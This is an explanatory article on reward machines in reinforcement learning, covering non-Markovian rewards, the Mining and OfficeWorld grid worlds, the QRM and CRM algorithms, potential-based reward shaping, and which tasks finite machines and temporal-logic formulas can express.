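# Stochastic Reward Machines and Structured Reward Specifications in Reinforcement Learning

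## Rewards that depend on earlier events

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. For many tasks, the reward depends on earlier events. For example, delivering a cup of coffee should earn a reward only if somebody asked for one. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that tracks the relevant past events and outputs the reward at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed the idea in 2018, and their paper *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the standard account. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022) extends the idea to rewards that vary at random, as market prices do.

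### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$, the agent chooses an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a number $r$, called the reward. The agent tries to learn a good policy $\pi$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

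The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $r(s, a, s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that $p$ and $r$ depend only on the current step, not on earlier events.

The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted return, the sum

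$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

in which later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the seventh step is worth $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ at the start. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected return from every state.

Q-learning is the best-known way of finding such a policy without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action: its current estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. After every step it updates one entry:

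$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far new evidence shifts the old estimate. Suppose the table starts at zero, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and some move earns 1 and ends the episode. Its entry rises to 0.5. In the next episode, the entry for the move before it rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$, although that move earned no reward. Over repeated episodes, value spreads backwards in this way until the estimates for the first moves of a long task reflect the reward at its end.

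The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The learning rate also has to shrink suitably when outcomes are random. Larger problems need a neural network in place of the table, which removes this guarantee. In the tabular case, the guarantee holds for random rewards if their distribution depends only on the current step, but not for rewards that depend on earlier steps.

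### The Mining world

Corazza and colleagues illustrate the problem with Mining, a grid world inspired by variations of the game Minecraft. The state is the field the agent stands on. The agent moves in the four compass directions and sometimes slips. In their sketch of the grid, two fields hold equipment, one holds gold, three hold platinum, six are traps, one is the marketplace and the rest are blank.

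The job is to fetch equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and carry the ore to the market. The order matters: ore collected without equipment earns nothing. Stepping on a trap ends the episode with a reward of zero. All payment comes at the market, and it varies with the purity of the ore and the day's prices, over which the agent has no influence. The authors model each payment with a uniform distribution, which makes every value in an interval equally likely. The mean of a random reward is its long-run average over many draws, so for a uniform distribution it is the midpoint of the interval. One ore fetches between 0.8 and 1.2, with mean 1, and the other between 0.9 and 1.3, with mean 1.1. (The paper contradicts itself on which is which. Its prose pays 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, while its worked example pays 1 for platinum. Going by the example, platinum is the cheaper ore.)

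Now consider the agent's last move, from the field next door onto the market square.

| What the agent did earlier | Mean reward for the same last move |
|---|---|
| Fetched equipment, then dug platinum | 1 |
| Fetched equipment, then dug gold | 1.1 |
| Walked over platinum without equipment | 0 |
| Fetched equipment, visited no mine | 0 |

The state, the action and the next state are identical in all four rows, so a function $r(s,a,s')$ would have to return the same number, or draw from the same distribution, every time. No such function fits these rewards because they are non-Markovian, meaning they depend on the history of the episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines* (Neider, 2023) gives a simpler example of the same pattern, with four walks that all end at a place D. The walks ABCD and ABBCD earn 1, while AD and ACD earn −1.

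Q-learning on the fields alone still produces a table of values, but they mean very little. If one arrival in ten comes with properly mined platinum and the other nine earn nothing, the value for the last move stays near 0.1 (ignoring whatever follows an unpaid visit), which is wrong for every history. It also changes whenever the agent's behavior does.

Even with better estimates, a policy that sees only the current field cannot do the task in general. For example, consider four fields in a row: market, start, equipment, platinum. The agent has to cross the equipment field moving right, dig up platinum, and then cross the equipment field again moving left. A policy that always makes the same move on that field never delivers anything. One that picks left or right with equal probability eventually brings ore to the market, but it takes many extra steps, and discounting reduces the value of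 the reward.

Gaon and Brafman, in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), describe the same failure in a coffee-making robot. Its user wants coffee only after asking for it, but the state does not include the request. Depending on how often requests come and how large the penalty for making coffee is, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, whether or not the user has asked. If a requested coffee is worth 1, making any coffee carries a penalty of $c$, and a fraction $q$ of occasions follow a request, then making coffee every time earns $q - c$ on average. The robot therefore settles on "always" if $q$ exceeds $c$ and on "never" if $q$ is less than $c$.

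### Labels

Most of what happens in an episode does not affect the reward, such as which blank fields the agent crosses in Mining. Researchers therefore describe the history using a few high-level events, which in Mining are E (equipment found), P (platinum found), G (gold found), M (marketplace reached) and T (fell into a trap). A label is the set of events that hold at one step. It may be empty, written ∅, or contain several events, so five events allow $2^5 = 32$ possible labels.

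A labelling function $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ maps each step to its label, which is a subset of the set of events $\mathcal{P}$. Corazza and colleagues suggest thinking of the labels as knowledge that the user provides. If the user has none, $L$ can return the step itself, but this makes the set of possible labels much larger. In Mining, the function looks up what is on the field the agent has just entered. On a real robot, it would be a detector, which can make mistakes.

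A trajectory is the full record of states and actions, $s_0 a_1 s_1 a_2 s_2 \dots a_k s_k$. Here is a successful one with seven moves, using the authors' label sequence and the payment fixed at its mean:

| Move | The agent steps onto | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | a blank field | ∅ | 0 |
| $a_2$ | equipment | {E} | 0 |
| $a_3$ | a blank field | ∅ | 0 |
| $a_4$ | platinum | {P} | 0 |
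| $a_5$ | a blank field | ∅ | 0 |
| $a_6$ | a blank field | ∅ | 0 |
| $a_7$ | the marketplace | {M} | 1 |

The label sequence is (∅, {E}, ∅, {P}, ∅, ∅, {M}) and the reward sequence is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The pair forms a trace. If the second label were ∅, as on a route that misses the equipment, the last reward would be 0 even though the final moves are the same.

### Putting the past into the state

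The obvious fix is to give the agent a memory and treat it as part of the state. The coffee robot needs one extra variable, which records whether an order is outstanding. In Mining, the agent must remember which of five situations it is in: no equipment yet, equipment but no ore, equipment and platinum, equipment and gold, or episode over. Pairing each field with one of these situations makes the reward Markovian again, because being on the field beside the market with platinum is now a different state from being there with nothing. The table grows at most fivefold. Remembering the full history would be impractical, since seven moves in four directions already allow $4^7 = 16{,}384$ action sequences.

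The early formal study of such rewards dates from 1996, when Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, defined a decision process whose reward function takes the whole history $\langle s_0, \dots, s_n \rangle$ as its input. Nobody can write such a function out as a list, because there are infinitely many histories. The authors instead chose a finite set of formulas $\varphi_i$ and attached a number $r_i$ to each:

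$$R(\langle s_0, \dots, s_n \rangle) = \sum \{\, r_i : \varphi_i \text{ is true of } \langle s_0, \dots, s_n \rangle \,\}$$

The formulas come from a temporal logic, which has operators for time such as "at some point in the past" and "ever since". For example, a formula can express that coffee arrives now and was requested earlier. Small changes to the formula restrict the reward to deliveries within $k$ steps of the request, or to the first delivery after it. The logic has no operators for the future, on the reasoning that an agent should earn rewards for what has happened.

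Bacchus and colleagues knew that extra variables would solve the problem in principle, but they objected that choosing good ones by hand takes "considerable cleverness", especially when the enlarged state space must stay small. Their algorithm chooses the variables automatically by attaching to each state a formula that records the relevant history. It outputs an ordinary MDP whose optimal policies are also optimal for the original problem. They were writing for planners, which are given the transition probabilities and the reward formulas, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually has neither.

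### What makes a reward specification structured

Reward machines keep the relevant history in a finite-state machine. A finite-state machine has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. It reads its inputs one at a time, and its current state is its only memory. Some finite-state machines also produce an output at each step, and in a reward machine these outputs are rewards. For Mining, the five situations are the states and the labels are the inputs. On {E} the machine moves from "no equipment yet" to "equipment but no ore", and on ∅ it stays in the same state. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), each state of a reward machine encodes "how far the agent has advanced toward the goal".

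A structured reward specification is a reward written in a form whose parts the learner can read and use. Examples include state machines and logical formulas like those of 1996. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) lists reward machines, regular expressions (patterns over sequences of symbols) and various temporal logics as formal languages for specifying tasks. Its example is a machine that gives a reward of 1 once the agent has reached a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. A learner with access to that machine can identify the task's stages and the event that ends each one.

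Ordinary reward code usually gives the learner no such access. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that there is little reason to hide the reward function, since in most applications a person had to program it. Yet the standard set-up treats it as a black box that the agent can query only for the reward in its current situation. The program may contain a variable called `has_equipment`, which serves the same purpose as a machine state, but the agent never sees it. Whether a reward is structured or opaque therefore depends less on how neatly it was written than on what information the learner receives.

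Current systems also specify rewards as opaque code. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes the reward function as executable code. To evaluate a candidate, the system trains a policy on it for a fixed number of steps and then measures the policy's performance on the task. The score has no analytic form, so the search for a better reward is black-box optimisation, and each candidate requires a training run.

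A learned reward model is even harder to break into stages. It is a neural network, typically trained on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, and its weights contain no explicit list of stages that a learner could look up. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, finds that rewards based on running the code still dominate in that field, while rewards based on preferences are growing fastest. Learned reward models do cover qualities that reward machines and formulas do not. For example, it is hard to say what labels a machine or formula would use for "this explanation is clear".

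Structure helps in a world like Mining because keeping track of five situations restores the Markov property, and with it the convergence guarantee of Q-learning. This argument relies on three assumptions: the labelling function is always right, the machine rewards what its designer wanted, and either somebody could write the machine down or the agent could infer it from noisy rewards at the market. What does the structure make more reliable, and under which assumptions?

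## Reward machines and how a learner uses them

A designer turns the five situations of the Mining world into a reward machine by writing two tables. For every combination of current situation and label, one table gives the next situation and the other gives the reward. An agent with access to these tables can look up rewards it never received and learn from them.

### The machine for Mining

Formally, a reward machine is a tuple $(V, v_I, 2^{\mathcal{P}}, \delta, \sigma)$. $V$ is a finite set of machine states, $v_I$ is the one in which every episode starts, and $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of possible labels. The two tables are functions:

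$$\delta : V \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to V \qquad\qquad \sigma : V \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

When the machine is in state $v$ and reads the label $\ell$, it moves to $\delta(v,\ell)$ and outputs the reward $\sigma(v,\ell)$. Both functions return a single value, so the same label sequence always produces the same reward sequence. (Market prices that vary at random need the stochastic version, whose outputs are probability distributions.)

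The machine that Corazza and colleagues draw for Mining, with payments fixed at their means, has five states:

| Machine state | What it records | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| $v_I$ | no equipment yet | on E to $v_1$, reward 0 |
| $v_1$ | equipment, no ore | on P to $v_2$, reward 0; on G to $v_3$, reward 0 |
| $v_2$ | equipment and platinum | on M to $v_T$, reward 1.1 |
| $v_3$ | equipment and gold | on M to $v_T$, reward 1 |
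| $v_T$ | episode over | nowhere |

The remaining transitions all give reward 0. A trap (T) sends every state to $v_T$, and any other label leaves the state unchanged. For example, if an agent has dug up platinum and then walks over gold, the machine stays in $v_2$, so the agent can neither swap its ore nor carry both kinds.

The machine's prices replace the ones from the authors' worked example, so platinum is the dearer ore from here on.

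On the label sequence of the successful walk, (∅, {E}, ∅, {P}, ∅, ∅, {M}), the machine starts in $v_I$ and passes through $v_I, v_1, v_1, v_2, v_2, v_2, v_T$. It outputs six zeros and then 1.1.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this kind of machine a simple reward machine. In their general version, each machine state outputs a whole reward function $r(s,a,s')$ instead of a number. This helps when the reward also depends on details that the labels leave out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. A general machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. Adding states adds memory, but the total is always finite, so no reward machine can keep an unlimited count.

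### The product process

The agent runs the machine alongside the environment and treats the pair $(s,v)$ as its state. The decision process over these pairs is the product process. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

$$p'\big((s',v') \mid (s,v), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } v' = \delta(v, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$r'\big((s,v), a, (s',v')\big) = \sigma\big(v, L(s,a,s')\big)$$

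The right-hand sides use only quantities from the current step. Earlier events affect the reward only through $v$, which is now part of the state, so the reward is Markovian. The product process is therefore an ordinary MDP, and Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy earns the same expected return in it as in the original task. Q-learning on the pairs keeps its convergence guarantee.

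In the earlier example, four fields lie in a row: market, start, equipment, platinum. A policy that always makes the same move on the equipment field cannot complete the task. In the product process, the field appears once with $v_1$ and once with $v_2$, and the optimal policy moves right in the first case and left in the second. It delivers the platinum in five moves, so its value at the start is $0.9^4 \times 1.1 \approx 0.72$.

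The drawback is a larger table. A learner that treats the pairs as unrelated has to learn separately for each machine state where the walls are and which way the market lies. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) point out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* that what the learner finds out about a move in one machine state does not help it in another, although the environment responds identically in both.

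### QRM: one step, several updates

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, removed this waste with an algorithm they called QRM, for "Q-learning for reward machines". QRM keeps a separate Q-function $Q^v$ for each machine state $v$. After a real step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and label $\ell$, it updates all of them. For every $v$, with $v' = \delta(v,\ell)$:

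$$Q^{v}(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^{v}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\sigma(v,\ell) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{v'}(s',a')\right]$$

If $v'$ ends the episode, the term with $\gamma$ is zero. The machine supplies the reward in this formula, so the agent can also compute the reward that the same step would have produced in other machine states. The agent chooses its next action using only the Q-function of its actual machine state.

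Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and an agent without equipment steps onto the market square. It has never entered the market from this side, so the entry for this move is 0 in every table. After earlier episodes, the highest entry for the market square is 0.4 in the table for $v_I$ and 0.6 in the table for $v_1$.

| Table | Reward on {M} | Next machine state | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
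| $v_I$ (actual state) | 0 | $v_I$ | $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ | 0.18 |
| $v_1$ | 0 | $v_1$ | $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ | 0.27 |
| $v_2$ | 1.1 | $v_T$ | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| $v_3$ | 1 | $v_T$ | 1 | 0.50 |

The agent received no reward for this step. Q-learning on the product process would have changed only the first row, recording that an agent without equipment gets no reward at the market. QRM also records that the same move earns a reward when the agent carries platinum or gold, although it has never mined either. The next time the agent moves onto the field where this step began, the $v_2$ table's entry for moving there rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.55 \approx 0.25$. An agent that wanders around empty-handed can thus learn the whole route to the market before it mines any platinum.

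These extra updates are legitimate because the machine state has no effect on how the agent moves. Trapasso and colleagues split the transition probability of the product process into two factors:

$$P(s',v' \mid s,v,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\; P(v' \mid v,s')$$

The first factor does not contain $v$, so the observed $s'$ is a fair sample for every machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to show that each QRM update is an ordinary Q-learning update on the product process, so QRM converges to an optimal policy under the conditions that Q-learning requires. (They write the second factor for labels that depend only on the new state, as in Mining.)

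The condition can fail when the environment's dynamics change from one phase to the next. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) deals with such environments and uses an automaton to track the phase. A step is then a valid sample only for automaton states that share the same dynamics, and a wrong guess about the phase gives a misleading sample to every state of that phase. The same problem would arise in Mining if heavy ore made the agent slip more often. A step taken empty-handed would then give the wrong slipping rate for $v_2$ and $v_3$, unless the designer added the load to the environment state.

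In a longer 2022 journal paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues recast the idea as "counterfactual experiences for reward machines", or CRM. After each real step, CRM generates one experience per machine state and passes them all to any off-policy learner, meaning one that can learn from actions its own policy would not have chosen. CRM and QRM are identical when values are stored in a table, but with neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an extra input.

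### Reward shaping over machine states

In Mining, the agent gets no reward until ore reaches the market, so it may search for a long time before it sees any. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but a badly chosen bonus can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a designer adds 0.3 for every step onto equipment. In the row of four fields, stepping back and forth between start and equipment forever is then worth $0.3/(1-0.81) \approx 1.58$. Delivering the platinum is worth only $0.72 + 0.3 + 0.81 \times 0.3 \approx 1.26$, including the two bonuses on the way, so the best policy is now to never deliver anything.

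Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, and the learner receives

$$r' + \gamma\,\Phi(s',v') - \Phi(s,v)$$

in place of $r'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, with $\Phi_t$ for the potential at step $t$, the added terms cancel in pairs:

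$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\right) = \gamma^T \Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, so only the first and last potentials remain in the sum. If $\Phi$ is zero in every terminal state, the sum is $-\Phi_0$, which depends on where the episode starts and not on what the agent does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, and the best policy doesn't change. In tasks that never end, the factor $\gamma^T$ makes the last term go to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the terminal potential has to be zero because no later step subtracts it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other bonus on transitions can make the learned policy suboptimal unless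 the designer knows more about the environment.

The theorem applies to reward machines without modification. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies a potential over machine states as a fixed rule on an enlarged state space, which here is the product process. When unreliable labels leave the machine state uncertain, a designer can base the shaping on a belief over machine states instead.

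Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone. They assume the agent can produce any label at will and calculate the best return $v^*$ from each machine state. For Mining with $\gamma = 0.9$, this return is 1.1 from $v_2$ and 1 from $v_3$. It is $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$ from $v_1$ and $0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$ from $v_I$. Each state's potential is the negative of this return, $\Phi = -v^*$.

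A step that leaves the machine in $v_I$ then earns a bonus of $0.891 - 0.9 \times 0.891 \approx 0.089$. The same calculation gives 0.099 in $v_1$ and 0.11 in $v_2$, so the agent collects a little more per step the further it has got. The final delivery of platinum earns $1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2$. Falling into a trap at the very start also earns 0.891, which looks like a mistake until one adds up whole episodes:

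| Behaviour | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Step into a trap on the first move | 0 | 0.891 |
| Wander forever without equipment | 0 | $0.0891/(1-0.9) = 0.891$ |
| Deliver platinum in five moves | 0.722 | 1.613 |

The difference in every row is 0.891, which equals $-\Phi(v_I)$. The same effect appears in an example from the paper, where the agent earns a positive reward for breaking a decoration. Giving bad endings a different potential cannot remove the effect, because the theorem requires the same potential for all endings.

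Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi$. Shaping is therefore equivalent to choosing different starting values, so it can speed up or slow down learning but does not change the policy that learning converges to. Bahrpeyma adds that this holds for tabular learners that choose actions in the usual ways, but may not hold for neural networks.

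### OfficeWorld and the original experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM in OfficeWorld, a grid world that later papers still use. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* specifies it as a 12 by 9 grid with walls. The agent sees only its position. It moves up, down, left or right, always in the intended direction, and stays put if it runs into a wall. Events occur when it reaches a coffee machine, the mail room, the office, one of four marked locations (A to D), or a decoration, which breaks when stepped on. In one short episode of the coffee task, the agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to a coffee machine, steps back, and walks two cells down to the office, where it earns a reward of 1.

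The agent had four tasks: bring coffee to the office, bring mail to the office, visit A, B, C and D in order, and bring both coffee and mail. It had to complete them all without breaking a decoration. Each task had its own reward machine, which gave a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise.

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with three baselines: Q-learning on the product process and two hierarchical methods. The hierarchical methods learn a routine for each subgoal, such as "reach a coffee machine", and a second policy that chooses among the routines. One of them also used the reward machine to rule out useless subgoals. A known weakness of hierarchical methods is that each routine takes the quickest way to its own subgoal, so the agent walks to the nearest coffee machine even if another one is closer to the route to the office.

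The office experiment had 30 independent trials, with 10% random actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$. A learning rate of 1 overwrites the old estimate, which works here because moves and rewards are deterministic. Learning was paused every 100 steps to measure the discounted reward as a fraction of the maximum. QRM learned all four tasks optimally within 50,000 steps. By then, the hierarchical methods had levelled off below the optimum, and Q-learning had not yet reached it.

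The results followed the same pattern in a Minecraft-like grid world with ten crafting tasks, on ten random maps with three trials each. The third domain was the water world, a box of bouncing coloured balls that the agent has to touch in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous in this domain, so QRM used neural networks instead of tables and lost its convergence guarantee. It still beat all three baselines on ten random maps.

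Two features of this design make QRM's lead hard to interpret. QRM used every step to update the machines of all the tasks, while the Q-learning baseline learned each task separately. Some of the advantage therefore came from sharing across tasks rather than across the states of one machine. The score also exaggerated small differences. In the paper's example, a policy that takes 104 steps when the optimal one takes 100 is only 4% slower, but it scores $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.41 with $\gamma = 0.8$.

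In their 2022 article, Toro Icarte and colleagues fixed both problems by switching to the average reward per step, on which the slower policy scores 0.96, and adding experiments with a single task. Over 60 trials in OfficeWorld, CRM again learned the optimal policies and still beat Q-learning on a single task, but by a smaller margin. A new hierarchical method, which takes its subgoals from the reward machine, learned faster at first but settled on suboptimal policies. In the Minecraft world, where rewards are rarer, CRM's lead over Q-learning was much larger.

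Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in both grid worlds, but it made the hierarchical method worse and lowered the performance of every method in the multitask water world experiments. It may have helped by offsetting initial Q-values that were too high. All Q-values started at 2, although no return in OfficeWorld exceeds 1. By Wiewiora's theorem, adding the potentials in the coffee task is equivalent to starting at 1.1 before the agent gets the coffee and 1.0 afterwards, so the agent had less overestimation to unlearn.

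The effect was largest in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Its first task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Over 20 runs, CRM averaged about 9 laps by the end of training, while the hierarchical method averaged about 6 because it ran at full speed into each turning point and overshot. The baseline without reuse had learned nothing better than random movement after 30 million steps and three days of computing.

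A second task was designed to be hard for CRM. The robot had to pass a chain of points and earned its large reward only at the last one. The hierarchical method finished in under 90 steps, while CRM needed 120 in some runs and was unreliable. Reuse depends on the agent reaching one stage of a task by chance while it is working on another. This happens constantly on a back-and-forth course, but on the chain the robot produces a step worth reusing only when it reaches the final point.

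CRM also needs more computation per step, since it makes one update per machine state, and with several tasks it does so for every state of every machine. The average running times were:

| Experiment | Baseline without reuse | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeWorld, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| OfficeWorld, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds |
| Minecraft world, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes |
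| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours |

In a simulator, where steps are cheap, this can cancel much of the gain. On a physical robot, steps are usually the scarce resource.

QRM now serves mostly as a baseline for newer methods. Trapasso and colleagues estimate the environment's transition probabilities once and use them to plan in every machine state. On five maps with seven reward machines each, their method was one to two orders of magnitude more sample-efficient than the methods they compared it with, including QRM.

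### Memory, reuse and readability

A reward machine can help in three ways, and the experiments measured only one of them.

The first benefit of a reward machine is memory, which makes the reward Markovian. For this, the agent needs only the machine's current state, not the functions $\delta$ and $\sigma$. All the baselines in the 2018 and 2022 experiments also had the current state, so the results don't show how much the memory helps. The case for memory rests on arguments such as the example of the row of four fields. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues also suggested that the memory would help agents that see only part of their environment, but they did not test this.

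The experiments did measure reuse of experience. To reuse experience, the agent needs $\delta$ and $\sigma$, because it has to compute rewards for machine states it is not in. The 2018 paper tested whether learning the parts of a task in parallel saves experience and whether QRM finds better policies than hierarchical methods. Both held in small simulated worlds, with a correct machine and event detectors that never failed.

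Readability is the third benefit. A reader can see from the five rows of the Mining table that an agent with platinum cannot switch to gold. But neither paper includes a test in which people read, write or correct a machine, so there is no data on how often they would catch an error. Missed errors matter because reuse speeds up learning whether or not the machine is right. If a designer swapped the prices of gold and platinum, QRM would learn to prefer the wrong ore just as quickly.

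## Which tasks a finite reward machine can express

The reward machine for Mining needs only five states because only five kinds of history matter for later rewards. An agent that found equipment after three moves has the same prospects as one that found it on the same field after three hundred, so the machine can treat them alike. Each kind of history needs its own state, so a finite reward machine can express only tasks with finitely many kinds.

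### Finitely many classes of history

Two label sequences are equivalent for a task if every continuation earns the same rewards after one as after the other. A reward machine with $n$ states sorts label sequences into at most $n$ groups, according to the state they lead to. Sequences in the same group are equivalent, because the machine's later outputs depend only on its current state and the labels still to come. No finite reward machine can therefore express a task with infinitely many equivalence classes. If there are finitely many classes, the smallest machine that expresses the task has one state per class.

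This is the reward version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about finite-state machines. The sets of sequences that these machines can recognise are called regular languages. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) use this term to state the limit: a reward machine can reward any behaviour that a regular language can represent.

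A finite reward machine cannot express the task "deliver as many parcels as you collected". The agent can collect any number of parcels at a depot (event C). Each time it reaches the customer's door (event D), it hands over one parcel if it has any, and it earns a reward of 1 if that was its last parcel. Every other step earns 0.

Suppose a machine with $n$ states could do this. The $n+1$ label sequences with $0, 1, \dots, n$ pickups outnumber its states, so two of them, with $i$ and $j$ pickups and $i < j$, lead to the same state. Suppose the agent then reaches the door $j$ times. After $j$ pickups, the last visit hands over the last parcel and should earn 1. After $i$ pickups, the bag is already empty by the last visit, which should earn 0. But the machine starts from the same state and reads the same labels in both cases, so it outputs the same reward, which is wrong in one of them.

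If the bag holds at most $n$ parcels, a finite machine exists, but the same argument shows that no two counts can share a state. The machine therefore needs at least $n+1$ states, one for each count from 0 to $n$. That many is enough, because C can move the machine up by one, D can move it down by one, and the move from 1 to 0 can output the reward.

Any time limit imposes a cap of this kind, since an episode of 100 steps has at most 100 pickups. In practice, then, the problem is usually the size of the machine and not whether one exists. The problem also disappears if the environment state already includes the number of parcels in the bag, because a general reward machine can output a reward function that reads it. (Aims about the spread of returns, such as avoiding rare heavy losses, are a separate difficulty, because the agent maximises an average.)

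### Compiling temporal logic

Designers don't have to draw the machine by hand. The formulas of Bacchus and colleagues looked back from the current step. Much later work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), whose operators look forward:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the next step |
| $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds eventually |
| $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ always holds |
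| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does, and $\psi$ does eventually hold |

In a finite episode, "eventually" and "always" extend only to the last step.

One way to compile a formula is to work out, after each label, what still has to happen for the formula to come true. Each distinct remainder becomes a machine state. Take the Mining task "fetch equipment and then reach the market, without stepping on a trap on the way":

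$$\varphi = \neg T \;\mathsf{U}\; (E \wedge \psi), \qquad \psi = \neg T \;\mathsf{U}\; M$$

An "until" formula holds now if its right side holds now, or if its left side holds now and the whole formula holds from the next step. Suppose the first label is {E}. The right side of $\varphi$ then needs only $\psi$ from here on, while the other option leaves $\varphi$ itself, so the remainder is "$\psi$ or $\varphi$". Any walk that satisfies $\varphi$ also satisfies $\psi$, so this simplifies to $\psi$. The other cases work in the same way, given that each field holds at most one thing:

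| What remains | On E | On M | On T | On other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi$ | $\psi$ | $\varphi$ | false | $\varphi$ |
| $\psi$ | $\psi$ | true | false | $\psi$ |

With "true" and "false" as end states, this is a finite-state machine with four states. The convention in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) can turn it into a reward machine by outputting 1 on any transition that enters a final state from a different state, and 0 on all others. Here "true" is the only final state, so only the step from $\psi$ to "true" earns a reward. A formula like $\mathsf{G}\neg T$ ("never step on a trap") can be confirmed only when the episode ends, so its machine also needs a label that marks the end.

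A compiled machine can be much larger than its formula. The formula $\mathsf{F}p_1 \wedge \mathsf{F}p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{F}p_k$ ("visit $k$ places in any order") gets one term longer with each place. Its machine needs a separate state for each set of visited places, because each set leaves different places to visit. It therefore has $2^k$ states, which is 1,024 for ten places and 1,048,576 for twenty. QRM updates every machine state after each step, so with twenty places it would make about a million updates per step.

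In the worst case, the size of the deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The usual translation first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. Making that automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially again.

Some small reward machines specify tasks that no LTL formula can express. For example, a machine with two states can reward every second visit to the market, but no LTL formula can express "an even number of visits".

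### Guards on the raw state

Whether a designer draws the reward machine or compiles it, someone must still write the labelling function. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes this step. Each transition in a symbolic reward machine has a guard, a formula about the raw environment state such as $2 \le x < 3$, and the machine takes the transition whose guard the new state satisfies. Every input must lead to exactly one next state, so guards that lead to different states may not overlap, and together the guards must cover every input.

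Krug and Neider's algorithm QSRM is QRM with guards in place of labels, and it has the same convergence guarantee. They tested it in a 15 by 11 version of OfficeWorld, where the agent had to visit one inner office, then another, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Every 5,000 steps they paused learning, ran the current policy 20 times and scored it as a fraction of the maximum reward. QRM and QSRM had identical results throughout and both reached 1.0, while Q-learning without a machine stayed well below that.

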